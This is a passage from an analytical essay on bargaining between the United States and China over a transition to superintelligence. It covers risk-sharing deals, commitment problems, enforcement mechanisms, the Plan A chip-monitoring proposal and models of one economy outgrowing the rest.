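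Someone with linear values can still gain a lot by, in effect, selling insurance to a risk-averse rival. At even odds, the linear side would accept about 5,000 of the 10,000 units instead of racing, and the logarithmic side would accept only 100, so 49 percent of the total is left over. If they split that surplus equally, the linear side ends up with about 75 percent of all resources, and the logarithmic side is still far better off than it would be in the race.

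The same trade works when two parties will either both do well or both do badly. Forethought describes Annie, who has linear values, and Bob, who has logarithmic ones. Each will get 100 units if the total turns out large and 10 if it turns out small, with equal chances. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she will give him 8 if it is small. Her average rises from 55 units to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would consider as good as his gamble rises from 31.6 to about 35.5.

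People can also trade on which moral view will turn out to be right. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory is correct, and that if it is, each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether it is correct. Each will have 50 units whatever happens. If Ben gives up all 50 of his units in the case where the theory is correct, in return for 6 of Ava's in the other case, Ben gains slightly and Ava's expected impact almost doubles, from 545 to about 1,040. Her impact can't rise much further, because Ben has only 50 units to sell. In a large market of people who don't share her concern, she could raise it about ninefold, and never more than tenfold, since the limit is one divided by the 10 percent chance. This could matter a good deal to a small group with linear values, because it could gain influence in the cases it cares about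 most without winning anything. As with the deal between the powers, people have to make these trades before they know the answer.

The surplus also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser falls back to 100 units instead of 1, losing is less bad, and the logarithmic surplus drops to 80 percent at even odds and 35 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning.

How much the winner wants matters even more. Suppose both powers have satiable values, so that neither gains anything from having more than 10 units. Then even a side that is certain to win needs only 10 units, and nearly all of the total is still available for a deal. The surplus in Forethought's model disappears only because the winner always wants more.

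### When the two sides see different odds

So far both powers have agreed on $p$. Suppose instead that each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each then demands at least 1,585 units, and because the two demands total much less than 10,000, a deal is still easy to find. If each believes its chance is 95 percent, each demands at least 6,310, and no division can satisfy both. With logarithmic utility, deals become impossible when both sides put their own chances above about 92 percent. With square-root utility, the threshold is about 70 percent. With linear utility, if a conflict would destroy nothing, a deal is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent.

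*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others" and will continue to do so. An American government that believed this might rate its chances of winning too high to accept a deal, though a public boast doesn't show what odds it would use in a negotiation.

Milder overconfidence can delay a deal that both sides would accept today. If each side thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, they might settle on 5,000 units each. But if each is also sure that a year of evidence will convince the other, it expects to get 5,789 units by waiting. It will then wait unless it expects to lose more than about 14 percent of that amount through the delay.

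In *Waiting to Persuade*, Yildiz (2004) studied this kind of delay with a model in which two players bargain over how to divide a prize. At each date, chance decides which of them makes an offer, and the player who gets to make more offers has the stronger position. Each believes that he will be chosen more often than his opponent expects, and both learn by watching who is chosen. Yildiz proved that they wait to agree until a date that both can work out at the start. If they learn slowly enough, they agree immediately, because neither has much hope of changing the other's mind. But however slowly they learn, the delay grows without limit as they become more patient. They settle when learning slows down, long before their disagreement has become negligible.

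In Yildiz's model, waiting only makes the prize worth less, and neither player can suddenly take all of it. If his reasoning carries over to AI, an abrupt transition is dangerous because the amount of news arriving each month would give the powers the strongest reason to wait just when the surplus might be about to disappear. A gradual transition would give them less reason to wait, unless they were very patient. Yildiz (2011) adds in *Bargaining with Optimism* that when a deadline is near, optimistic bargainers put off agreement until just before it. Two powers racing to build superintelligence might also wait, but miss the deadline because they didn't know when it was.

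Keeping talks going continuously may help. Ortner (2012), in *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, found that optimists bargaining over a surplus that changes at random may delay agreement wastefully, but that the waste disappears if they can make offers as often as they like.

Overconfident rivals may even welcome the contest. Hirshleifer used horse racing to explain why. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage, and society gains only $5 from learning which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse won't pay for the race alone, but several such owners will pay for it together. Similarly, two governments that are each sure of winning may see a race to superintelligence as a chance to prove it.

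A deal would be easiest if both sides were equally ignorant of the odds, since each would then put its chances at about one half. In practice, though, each government probably knows more about its own laboratories than about its rival's, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race could produce pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken.

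Suppose that both powers have square-root utility and that the United States knows whether its chance of winning is 50 or 95 percent, while China considers the two equally likely. A United States with a 95 percent chance would need about 9,035 units to give up the race. China could offer that much and keep less than 1,000 units, or it could offer a little over 2,550, which only a United States with a 50 percent chance would accept. The low offer is better for China on average, so if the American chance is really 95 percent, the talks fail even though both sides would have preferred some division to racing. The United States could try to prove its strength, but that would mean disclosing how far its laboratories have got. With logarithmic utility, China would be too afraid of losing to gamble, and it would make the high offer.

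### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Forethought compares early deals with a thought experiment in political philosophy, in which people choose the rules of a society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in it they will occupy. The economist John Harsanyi (1955) showed that if such people maximise expected utility, they will choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls (1971) argued that they would instead choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off.

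Harsanyi's and Rawls's rules both recommend an even split between two powers with logarithmic or square-root utility. If the powers have linear utility, the sum of utilities is the same however the resources are divided, so Harsanyi's rule ranks every division equally, while Rawls's still recommends an even split. Philosophers also dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism without a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

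The two powers are behind only a partial veil, because each already has some idea of its chances. As the odds become clearer, the terms depend less on what would be good for both and more on what each could get without a deal, which is why the division in the first table goes from 50:50 to 96:4. A community that already knows it will lose isn't behind the veil at all, and it has no chance of winning to trade away.

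The same thing can happen inside a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that virtually all Americans might agree today that no single person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend it, and it will be too late to impose the restrictions that nearly everyone would once have accepted.

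Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make them before reflecting enough to understand what they were giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, leaving much of that wealth with a small group of insiders. Forethought proposes safeguards such as a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit. It tentatively concludes that some early deals, above all between major powers, are still worth making possible.

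## Can an agreement hold while power shifts quickly, and would a slower transition help?

Suppose the United States and China agree on an even split before either is ahead. If one of them later becomes strong enough to take everything, no higher authority can make it hand over half. The side that expects to become weaker can foresee this when it signs, and it may conclude that it should fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from the deal, but the side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep it.

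James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because fighting is costly and risky, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. He found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach it. One is private information, as when China cannot tell how strong the American position is. The other is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if nobody has any secrets. In Fearon's account of preventive war, both states know exactly how strong each of them is and will be. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

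Fearon's main illustration is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

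### The same loss of power, fast and slow

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) works out how fast power has to shift before a bargain fails. In its model, two sides divide a prize that pays out every year. Either side can fight to win all of it, but fighting destroys part of its value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is 100 a year and each side values next year's payment at 90 percent of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1,000. If fighting destroys a tenth of it, the winner gets 900.

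Suppose also that the declining side would win a war today with a probability of 50 percent, and next year with a probability of only 10 percent. Fighting now is worth half of 900, or 450. From next year on, the rising side can get 90 percent of 900, or 810, by fighting, so no promise to accept less than that is believable. The most that peace can offer the declining side is all of this year's 100, plus whatever the rising side could credibly leave it afterwards:

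$$100 + 0.9 \times (1{,}000 - 810) = 271.$$

The declining side therefore fights, although the war destroys 100 that the two could have shared.

Suppose instead that its chance of winning falls by 5 points a year. If it takes this year's 100 and fights next year at 45 percent, it gets $100 + 0.9 \times 405$, or about 464, which is more than the 450 it gets by fighting now. Waiting is also better in every later year. After eight years its chance has fallen to 10 percent, as before, but without a war.

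In the table, the declining side's odds drop once from 50 percent and then stay constant. In each case, that side gets all of this year's 100. The lower value of peace assumes that the rising side afterwards gives the declining side only what it could get by fighting. The higher value assumes that the rising side gives the most it could credibly promise.

| Drop within one year | Fighting now | Peace, lowest | Peace, highest | Result |
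|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 450 | 464 | 554 | Peace |
| 10 points | 450 | 424 | 514 | Depends on the terms |
| 15 points | 450 | 384 | 474 | Depends on the terms |
| 20 points | 450 | 343 | 433 | War |
| 40 points | 450 | 181 | 271 | War |

Powell's general condition for a breakdown is

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - \left[M_1(t) + M_2(t)\right].$$

Here $B$ is the value of the whole prize, $\delta$ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example), and $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ are what the rising and the declining side could each secure by fighting at time $t$. The left side measures how much power shifts in one period. The right side is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. A drop of 40 points makes the left side 279 and the right side 100, so the bargain fails.

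More destructive wars make peace easier to keep. If fighting destroyed half of the prize, attacking now would be worth only 250 to the declining side, while peace could be worth as much as 550, even if that side were sure to lose any war from next year on. No shift of power could then make war unavoidable, which is one reason to expect nuclear weapons to restrain both powers. Fear of losing everything restrains them too. The sides in Powell's model care only about average outcomes, whereas powers as risk-averse as those in the previous section's model would need a much stronger reason to gamble. But if a rising power is certain to win without any losses, it cannot credibly promise anything.

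### What the declining side keeps

In the eight-year case the two sides avoid war, but their initial division does not last. The rising side only has to make waiting as good as fighting for the declining side. It can do that by giving up 85.5 of the 100 in the first year, a little less each year until it gives up 54 in the eighth, and then 9 a year forever. That might suit a government that cares mostly about the next decade, but it is a poor result for people who want a lasting share of the future for their values.

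The rising side also needs something to give the declining side early on. In Powell's model the prize is the same size every year, but nearly all the resources at stake in the AI transition, such as the sun's output and other stars, will become usable only after power has shifted. In the extreme case, the prize yields nothing until the declining side's chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent, and neither side minds waiting. The rising side can then insist on 81 percent of the prize. The declining side can expect at most 19 percent if it waits, against 45 percent if it fights now, so it fights whether the decline takes one year or eight. A slower transition makes peace easier only if the rising side can share resources along the way, or if both sides find a way to hold it to its promises.

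Fearon suggests a remedy that does not rely on promises, in which the rising state hands over some of the sources of its strength. Under the old European practice of compensation, states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for the front-runner to give its rival chips, models or a stake in its main project, so that the balance of power does not shift. Forethought mentions a proposal of this kind by Goldstein and Salib (2025), for the major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. American policy mostly does the opposite. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Washington restricts China's access to advanced technology and high-end chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors.

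### Four ways to keep a deal

Forethought's paper on early agreements discusses several ways two powers might hold each other to a division of resources. Its author is unsure whether these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, and thinks the powers could combine them. The paper does not analyse how each method would fare at different speeds of transition, but the speed matters a great deal.

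The powers could agree to grow in proportion and to retaliate against small breaches. This can work if each can observe the other's strength, no single breach is decisive and both care enough about the future. The SALT and START nuclear treaties rested on roughly this idea, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. Suppose one side secretly grows at twice the agreed pace for a month before inspectors notice. If capability was supposed to double every year, the cheater is 6 percent ahead, and the other side has plenty of time to respond. If it was supposed to double every two weeks, the cheater is about 4.5 times as capable as the other side. Inspectors would then have to check compliance weekly or daily, and governments would have to retaliate just as quickly.

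If power shifts fast enough, a single breach of an agreement could decide the contest before the other side can retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and repeated dealings do not help because the one who is shot cannot retaliate.

A more modest method is to agree in stages. The first deal might cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commit the parties to negotiating the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and Forethought thinks this provision may have made the treaty possible. If output doubled every year instead of every 30 years, a review would have to come after one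 year to follow the same amount of growth.

Reviews help only while the odds remain fairly even. If one party is much stronger at a review, it will get terms that reflect its strength, and the original deal loses most of its insurance value. In an abrupt transition, a winner might emerge before the first review. A gradual one leaves room for several reviews, but the stronger side can move the terms a little further in its own favour each time, as in the decline from 85.5 to 9. Forethought also warns that both sides may race for the best position in the next negotiation.

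Advanced AI might let governments bind themselves to agreements in ways they cannot today. Each could hand some decisions to AI systems built to retaliate against a breach of the agreement, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack after the leadership had been killed, used a cruder version of this principle. AI systems could also respond proportionately to small breaches. A government could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect them. Inspection would be the hard part, because the other side would have to be sure that the systems would do what their owner claimed.

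The two powers could also jointly build a separate enforcer, an impartial AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish either of them. Such a force has never been feasible, because whoever captured it would rule everyone, but Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. The powers might go further and merge some of their functions, as the early members of the European Union did with trade policy and competition rules, partly to make conflict between them less thinkable.

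AI-based self-commitment and a joint enforcer both need AI that two rivals trust with enormous power, and this may not exist until the transition is well under way. In an abrupt transition, systems able to enforce a deal might appear within weeks of systems able to break it, and the chance to make a deal would probably pass before anyone had tested the enforcement systems. Current models are not reassuring. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A gradual transition would give both sides years to build enforcement systems and find their faults, while their chances of winning were still even enough for both to want such systems.

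### Threatening to sabotage the front-runner

A state might not need an enforcer if it could itself stop a rival from breaking away. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other through what they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a project seemed close to giving one state control over the others, its rivals would disable it, by cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary. Under the proposal, the prospect of this sabotage would keep any state from trying.

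Forethought compares letting each power keep some means of disabling the other's AI to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear weapons so that both sides remained vulnerable. Under such an arrangement, the front-runner needs a much larger advantage before it can gain from breaking a deal. In Powell's terms, the threat stops the odds of winning from shifting as far as they otherwise would, which preserves the even odds that the gains from agreeing on shares depend on.

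The main criticism of deterrence by sabotage is that a state has to see a breakaway coming. Forethought warns that the key technologies could be fairly easy to amass in secret. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a much better algorithm running inside it. If a state takes eight weeks to notice a breakaway and decide what to do, a project whose capability doubles yearly will improve by about 11 percent in that time. A project that doubles every two weeks will become 16 times as capable and may be able to defend itself. Deterrence by sabotage is therefore weakest in a fast transition, when a rival most needs it.

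Sabotage could also start the war it is supposed to prevent. It is less damaging to the attacker than open war, so a declining state might attack on weaker evidence, and the victim might retaliate more severely. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and concludes that his two mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

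### Plan A

The fullest proposal for slowing the transition is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal. Both countries regulate frontier AI together, so that each can take the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

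*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises a timeline in which AI improves quickly in the early 2030s under joint supervision. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause development once systems are about as capable as human geniuses, while researchers work on making them reliably do what people intend. The countries then deploy millions of these systems.

The plan depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that most of them sit in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move these to licensed data centres called "whitesites," which the other side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring technology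 would take one to two years to develop.

If one country hid all of the missing 1.5 percent of chips and the two countries split the rest equally, each would have about 33 times as many chips in its whitesites as were hidden. A secret project would need about five doublings in algorithmic efficiency to make up the difference, and it would probably find them slowly with so few chips for experiments. Better algorithms are still the obvious weak point, because auditors can count chips much more easily than they can track ideas. Plan A therefore also tries to slow research on algorithms, so that most progress comes from adding computing power.

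Even this slowed transition would be fast by ordinary standards. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of the launch post, world output in the scenario grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, despite negotiated limits on AI and robots. The delay is also temporary, because the plan assumes it would take about ten years for someone to be able to build computing power that inspectors cannot track. Any division of resources that relies on inspections would need some other support by then.

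The monitoring technology also has a deadline. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, governments would have to start building the monitoring tools almost at once.

Rodriguez and Cox say the plan's aims include spreading the benefits of AI and avoiding the concentration of unprecedented power in a few hands. In the scenario, a "Citizen's Dividend" makes the average person's wealth grow about as fast as world output. This could be nearly all that people with satiable values want. But a dividend only provides income, and the two governments would still set the limits on AI and robots. A minority that wanted to direct a large part of the future's resources would also need a say in those decisions.

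*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before one country destroys the other's most valuable investments and the other retaliates in kind. It asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." It also argues that there is very little reason to expect wise decisions from a body that weights countries by their bargaining power.

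Countries outside the deal have a stronger complaint, because two governments would be deciding for everyone. Plan A would give the religious community from the opening example ten more years to find sympathisers in Washington or Beijing, but no vote. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that smaller countries feared the three would divide the world into spheres of influence and make decisions without consulting Ukraine and Europe. An AI agreement between the United States and China would raise the same fear, with much more at stake.

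Other critics doubt that the politics would work. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan puts its own chance of happening at only 3 to 15 percent, and the chance that the agreement, once made, would fail or be badly weakened within a decade at about 48 percent. Together these figures imply a chance of about 2 to 8 percent that the plan happens and the agreement lasts the decade. Friedman argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy requires. The reader who quoted the footnote asks why a frightened American government would not just take over the AI companies, and doubts that private ownership could survive a deal with China. If that is right, the plan might keep power divided between two countries while concentrating it within each.

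*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stopping the race instead of managing it, by preventing developers from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. It acknowledges that this would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through verification and impose costs on industry and financial markets. In a bargain over shares of the future, China would find the deal attractive because the United States would give up its lead.

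### What has changed since September 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

On 12 September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. In practice, they were competing with one another, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public,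 and the White House did not want to lose its edge over China.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. According to Axios, he proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Even if AI systems could design their successors in two weeks, the pause would limit a company to fewer than five generations a year. It would not stop a company from making improvements without a new model, and it would apply only to companies under American law.

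Anthropic also acted alone. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship from November to January. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would continue and make up for part of the delay. Six weeks is a sizeable part of a lead measured in months, so the decision is some evidence that a company will accept a competitive disadvantage, though the delay is much shorter than the ten years in Plan A.

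On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. If every developer observed such limits, the front-runner would have to wait while its rivals caught up, and the odds between them would move back towards even. If only American companies observed them, China could overtake them.

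David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found that the agreement was not in any written statement from the talks.

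Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump announcing some "joint guardrails" with China and telling the same reporters that "whoever wins SI wins." Trump was open to moderate safety rules as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent treated the agreement on military decisions as separate from the race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead."

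## Can a gradual transition close the chance as well?

A slower transition gives rival powers more time to make and test agreements, but it doesn't guarantee that weaker groups will still have anything to bargain with at the end. One economy could outgrow the others over decades, or use a temporary lead to claim most of space. Several powers could make their current division of resources permanent. Most people could lose their influence because nobody needs their work any more.

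### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep the same shares of the world economy. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both grew by 3 percent a year it would still be eight times the size in a century. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all work. An economy could then invest its output in more workers, who would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. He illustrates this with the equation

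$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times the country's current output.

Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else together produces 40, and the two sides neither trade with nor copy each other. The leader has grown tenfold once $1 - 60kt = 0.1$, which means $kt = 0.015$. By then the others have grown to $40/(1 - 0.6) = 100$, against the leader's 600, so the split has gone from 60:40 to 86:14. When the leader has grown a hundredfold, the others have about 118 units against 6,000, and the split is 98:2. The formula eventually makes the leader's output infinite, which is impossible in a real economy, but even then the others have only tripled.

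Most of the change in the split comes late. If the leader initially grows by 3 percent a year, its first tenfold increase takes 30 years and its second takes three. After 20 years the split is still only 69:31. The others follow the same curve as the leader and stay about 17 years behind throughout. A transition could therefore look gradual for a generation and then leave the rest of the world only a few years before its bargaining position collapsed.

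Davidson says one country could end up with nearly all output only if growth became fast enough to double output every couple of years. He thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

### Why it would take a concerted effort

The formula leaves out trade. Countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. If the United States, with about 25 percent of world output, cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, its share would fall below 5 percent by the time the others had grown tenfold. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates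 that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent by itself.

No country is self-sufficient. A country that stopped trading would have to recreate ASML's chip-printing machines and much else, and Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would keep that share, but it would need about 1.6 doublings to recover its earlier output. That takes 11 days if output doubles every week and more than six years if it doubles every four years. This loss would therefore be much harder to bear in a gradual transition, when voters would feel it for years. Davidson thinks a leader could avoid most of it by decoupling slowly, or by using its strong position to negotiate a trade deal that preserved its lead.

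Davidson finds the objection about diffusion more convincing. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies others had invented. The Chinese developers of the DeepSeek-R1 model copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing power, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the output of a leader's AI and take apart the robots the leader exports. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making sales that would raise national income. Many Americans would also object to shutting out friendly democracies and making everyone poorer.

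Davidson sees two ways a leader might make the effort anyway. A small group that had seized power could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block the sales. Or the United States and its allies could extend their current controls on chip exports until they had outgrown the authoritarian countries, and a bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

Members of a bloc that did this might fear that some of them would later do it to the others. If 51 people out of 100 can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody. Davidson doubts that the fear would stop them, because a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away. If he is right, the religious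 community from the opening example could be rich inside the winning bloc and still have no say in its decisions. Outside the bloc, it would have very little to trade.

Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A company would find it harder. If it acquired \$1 trillion of factories and robots and had nine months before its rivals caught up in AI, its equipment would have to double every month to exceed the roughly \$400 trillion that everyone else owns. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after AI reaches human level, though he later thought faster doubling was more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would have to keep its AI lead for nearly nine years. A gradual transition therefore offers real protection against a single company,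 but less against a large bloc.

### When does a lead feed itself?

Davidson's formula takes for granted that size feeds growth. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, instead works out the conditions under which a leader's gap widens or closes. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI ($\Delta x$), in how widely they use it ($\Delta z$) and in the hardware that runs it ($\Delta h$). All gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means a twofold advantage and a gap of 4.6 a hundredfold one. They change over time as follows:

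$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta\dot{x} &= \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)\\
\Delta\dot{z} &= \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)\\
\Delta\dot{h} &= \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h
\end{aligned}$$

The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. Each $\lambda$ describes how a gap changes by itself. It is negative if rivals catch up, while $\lambda_x$ is positive if better AI helps its owner improve AI further, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. The other terms link the gaps. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used ($\beta$), better AI is used more widely ($\rho$), a shortage of hardware slows its spread ($\tau$), and a bloc with more income ($\Delta y$) buys more hardware ($\mu$).

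Sytsma separates four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment follows productivity.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The gap widens if use and quality reinforce each other faster than rivals catch up | The gap widens if extra income buys hardware faster than the hardware lead erodes |
| Slow investment | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, use and quality reinforce one another with delays, and no simple condition exists |

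When hardware is plentiful, a lead can keep growing even if rivals steadily copy the leader's technology ($\lambda_x < 0$), provided that $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, every gap would halve in about five years on its own ($\lambda = -0.15$), with $\beta = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.4$ and $\mu = 0.05$. With plentiful hardware, $\beta\rho$ would be 0.08 and $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ about 0.02, so the gap would widen. When hardware is scarce and investment fast, the condition becomes $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$. The left side is 0.010 and the right side 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. Scarce chips can therefore hold a leader back, but they protect its lead if it reinvests enough of its income in hardware.

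Most of these numbers are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 4,000 contests over 20 years, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's. Such a gap requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for two decades.

That half depends heavily on Sytsma's choice to draw $\lambda_x$ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which meant that about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs contained an intelligence explosion from the start. Combining this with the published counts gives a rough breakdown.

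| Result after 20 years | All runs | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closing | 21% | None | About 56% |
| Gap widening, but below 100-fold | 28% | About 22% | About 38% |
| Gap of 100-fold or more | 51% | About 78% | About 5% |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 82 did so without an explosion. In 80 of those, the leader kept turning income into hardware, and in the other two, use and quality reinforced each other enough to produce the gap. Still, extreme dominance seems rare without an explosion, at least within 20 years. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer at the end, which leaves a follower plenty of time.

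With fast investment, lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap only from 46 to 62 percent. The gap closed in about 20 percent of runs regardless of the head start. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about 10 years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, so in this model an explosion can happen during a transition that would count as gradual.

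Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure expansion. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and procurement rules to limit where the leader can sell its AI. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

| Response | Strength | With an explosion | Without one |
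|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

With an explosion, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early, and the odds drop quickly as the gap grows. Sytsma therefore advises preparing to act early and argues that timing matters more than strength. The figures support this for explosions. Without an explosion, strength matters at least as much, since strong denial prevents three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial does from the same starting point, though these figures come from only about 80 cases. A bloc with a fifth of the leader's income could deny it chips only if it controlled something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML, and a small community controls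 nothing like that.

For simplicity, the model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that its owners never lose control of it, and that the strength of each feedback stays constant for 20 years. It also assumes that the two blocs don't trade and that nobody forms an alliance against the leader. Sytsma finds that the first assumption isn't essential, because a lead can still reinforce itself when people remain partly useful. The assumption of constant feedback matters more, because if rivals copied faster as they fell further behind, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size. Sytsma also stresses that such an advantage need not be permanent and does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

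### First claims on space

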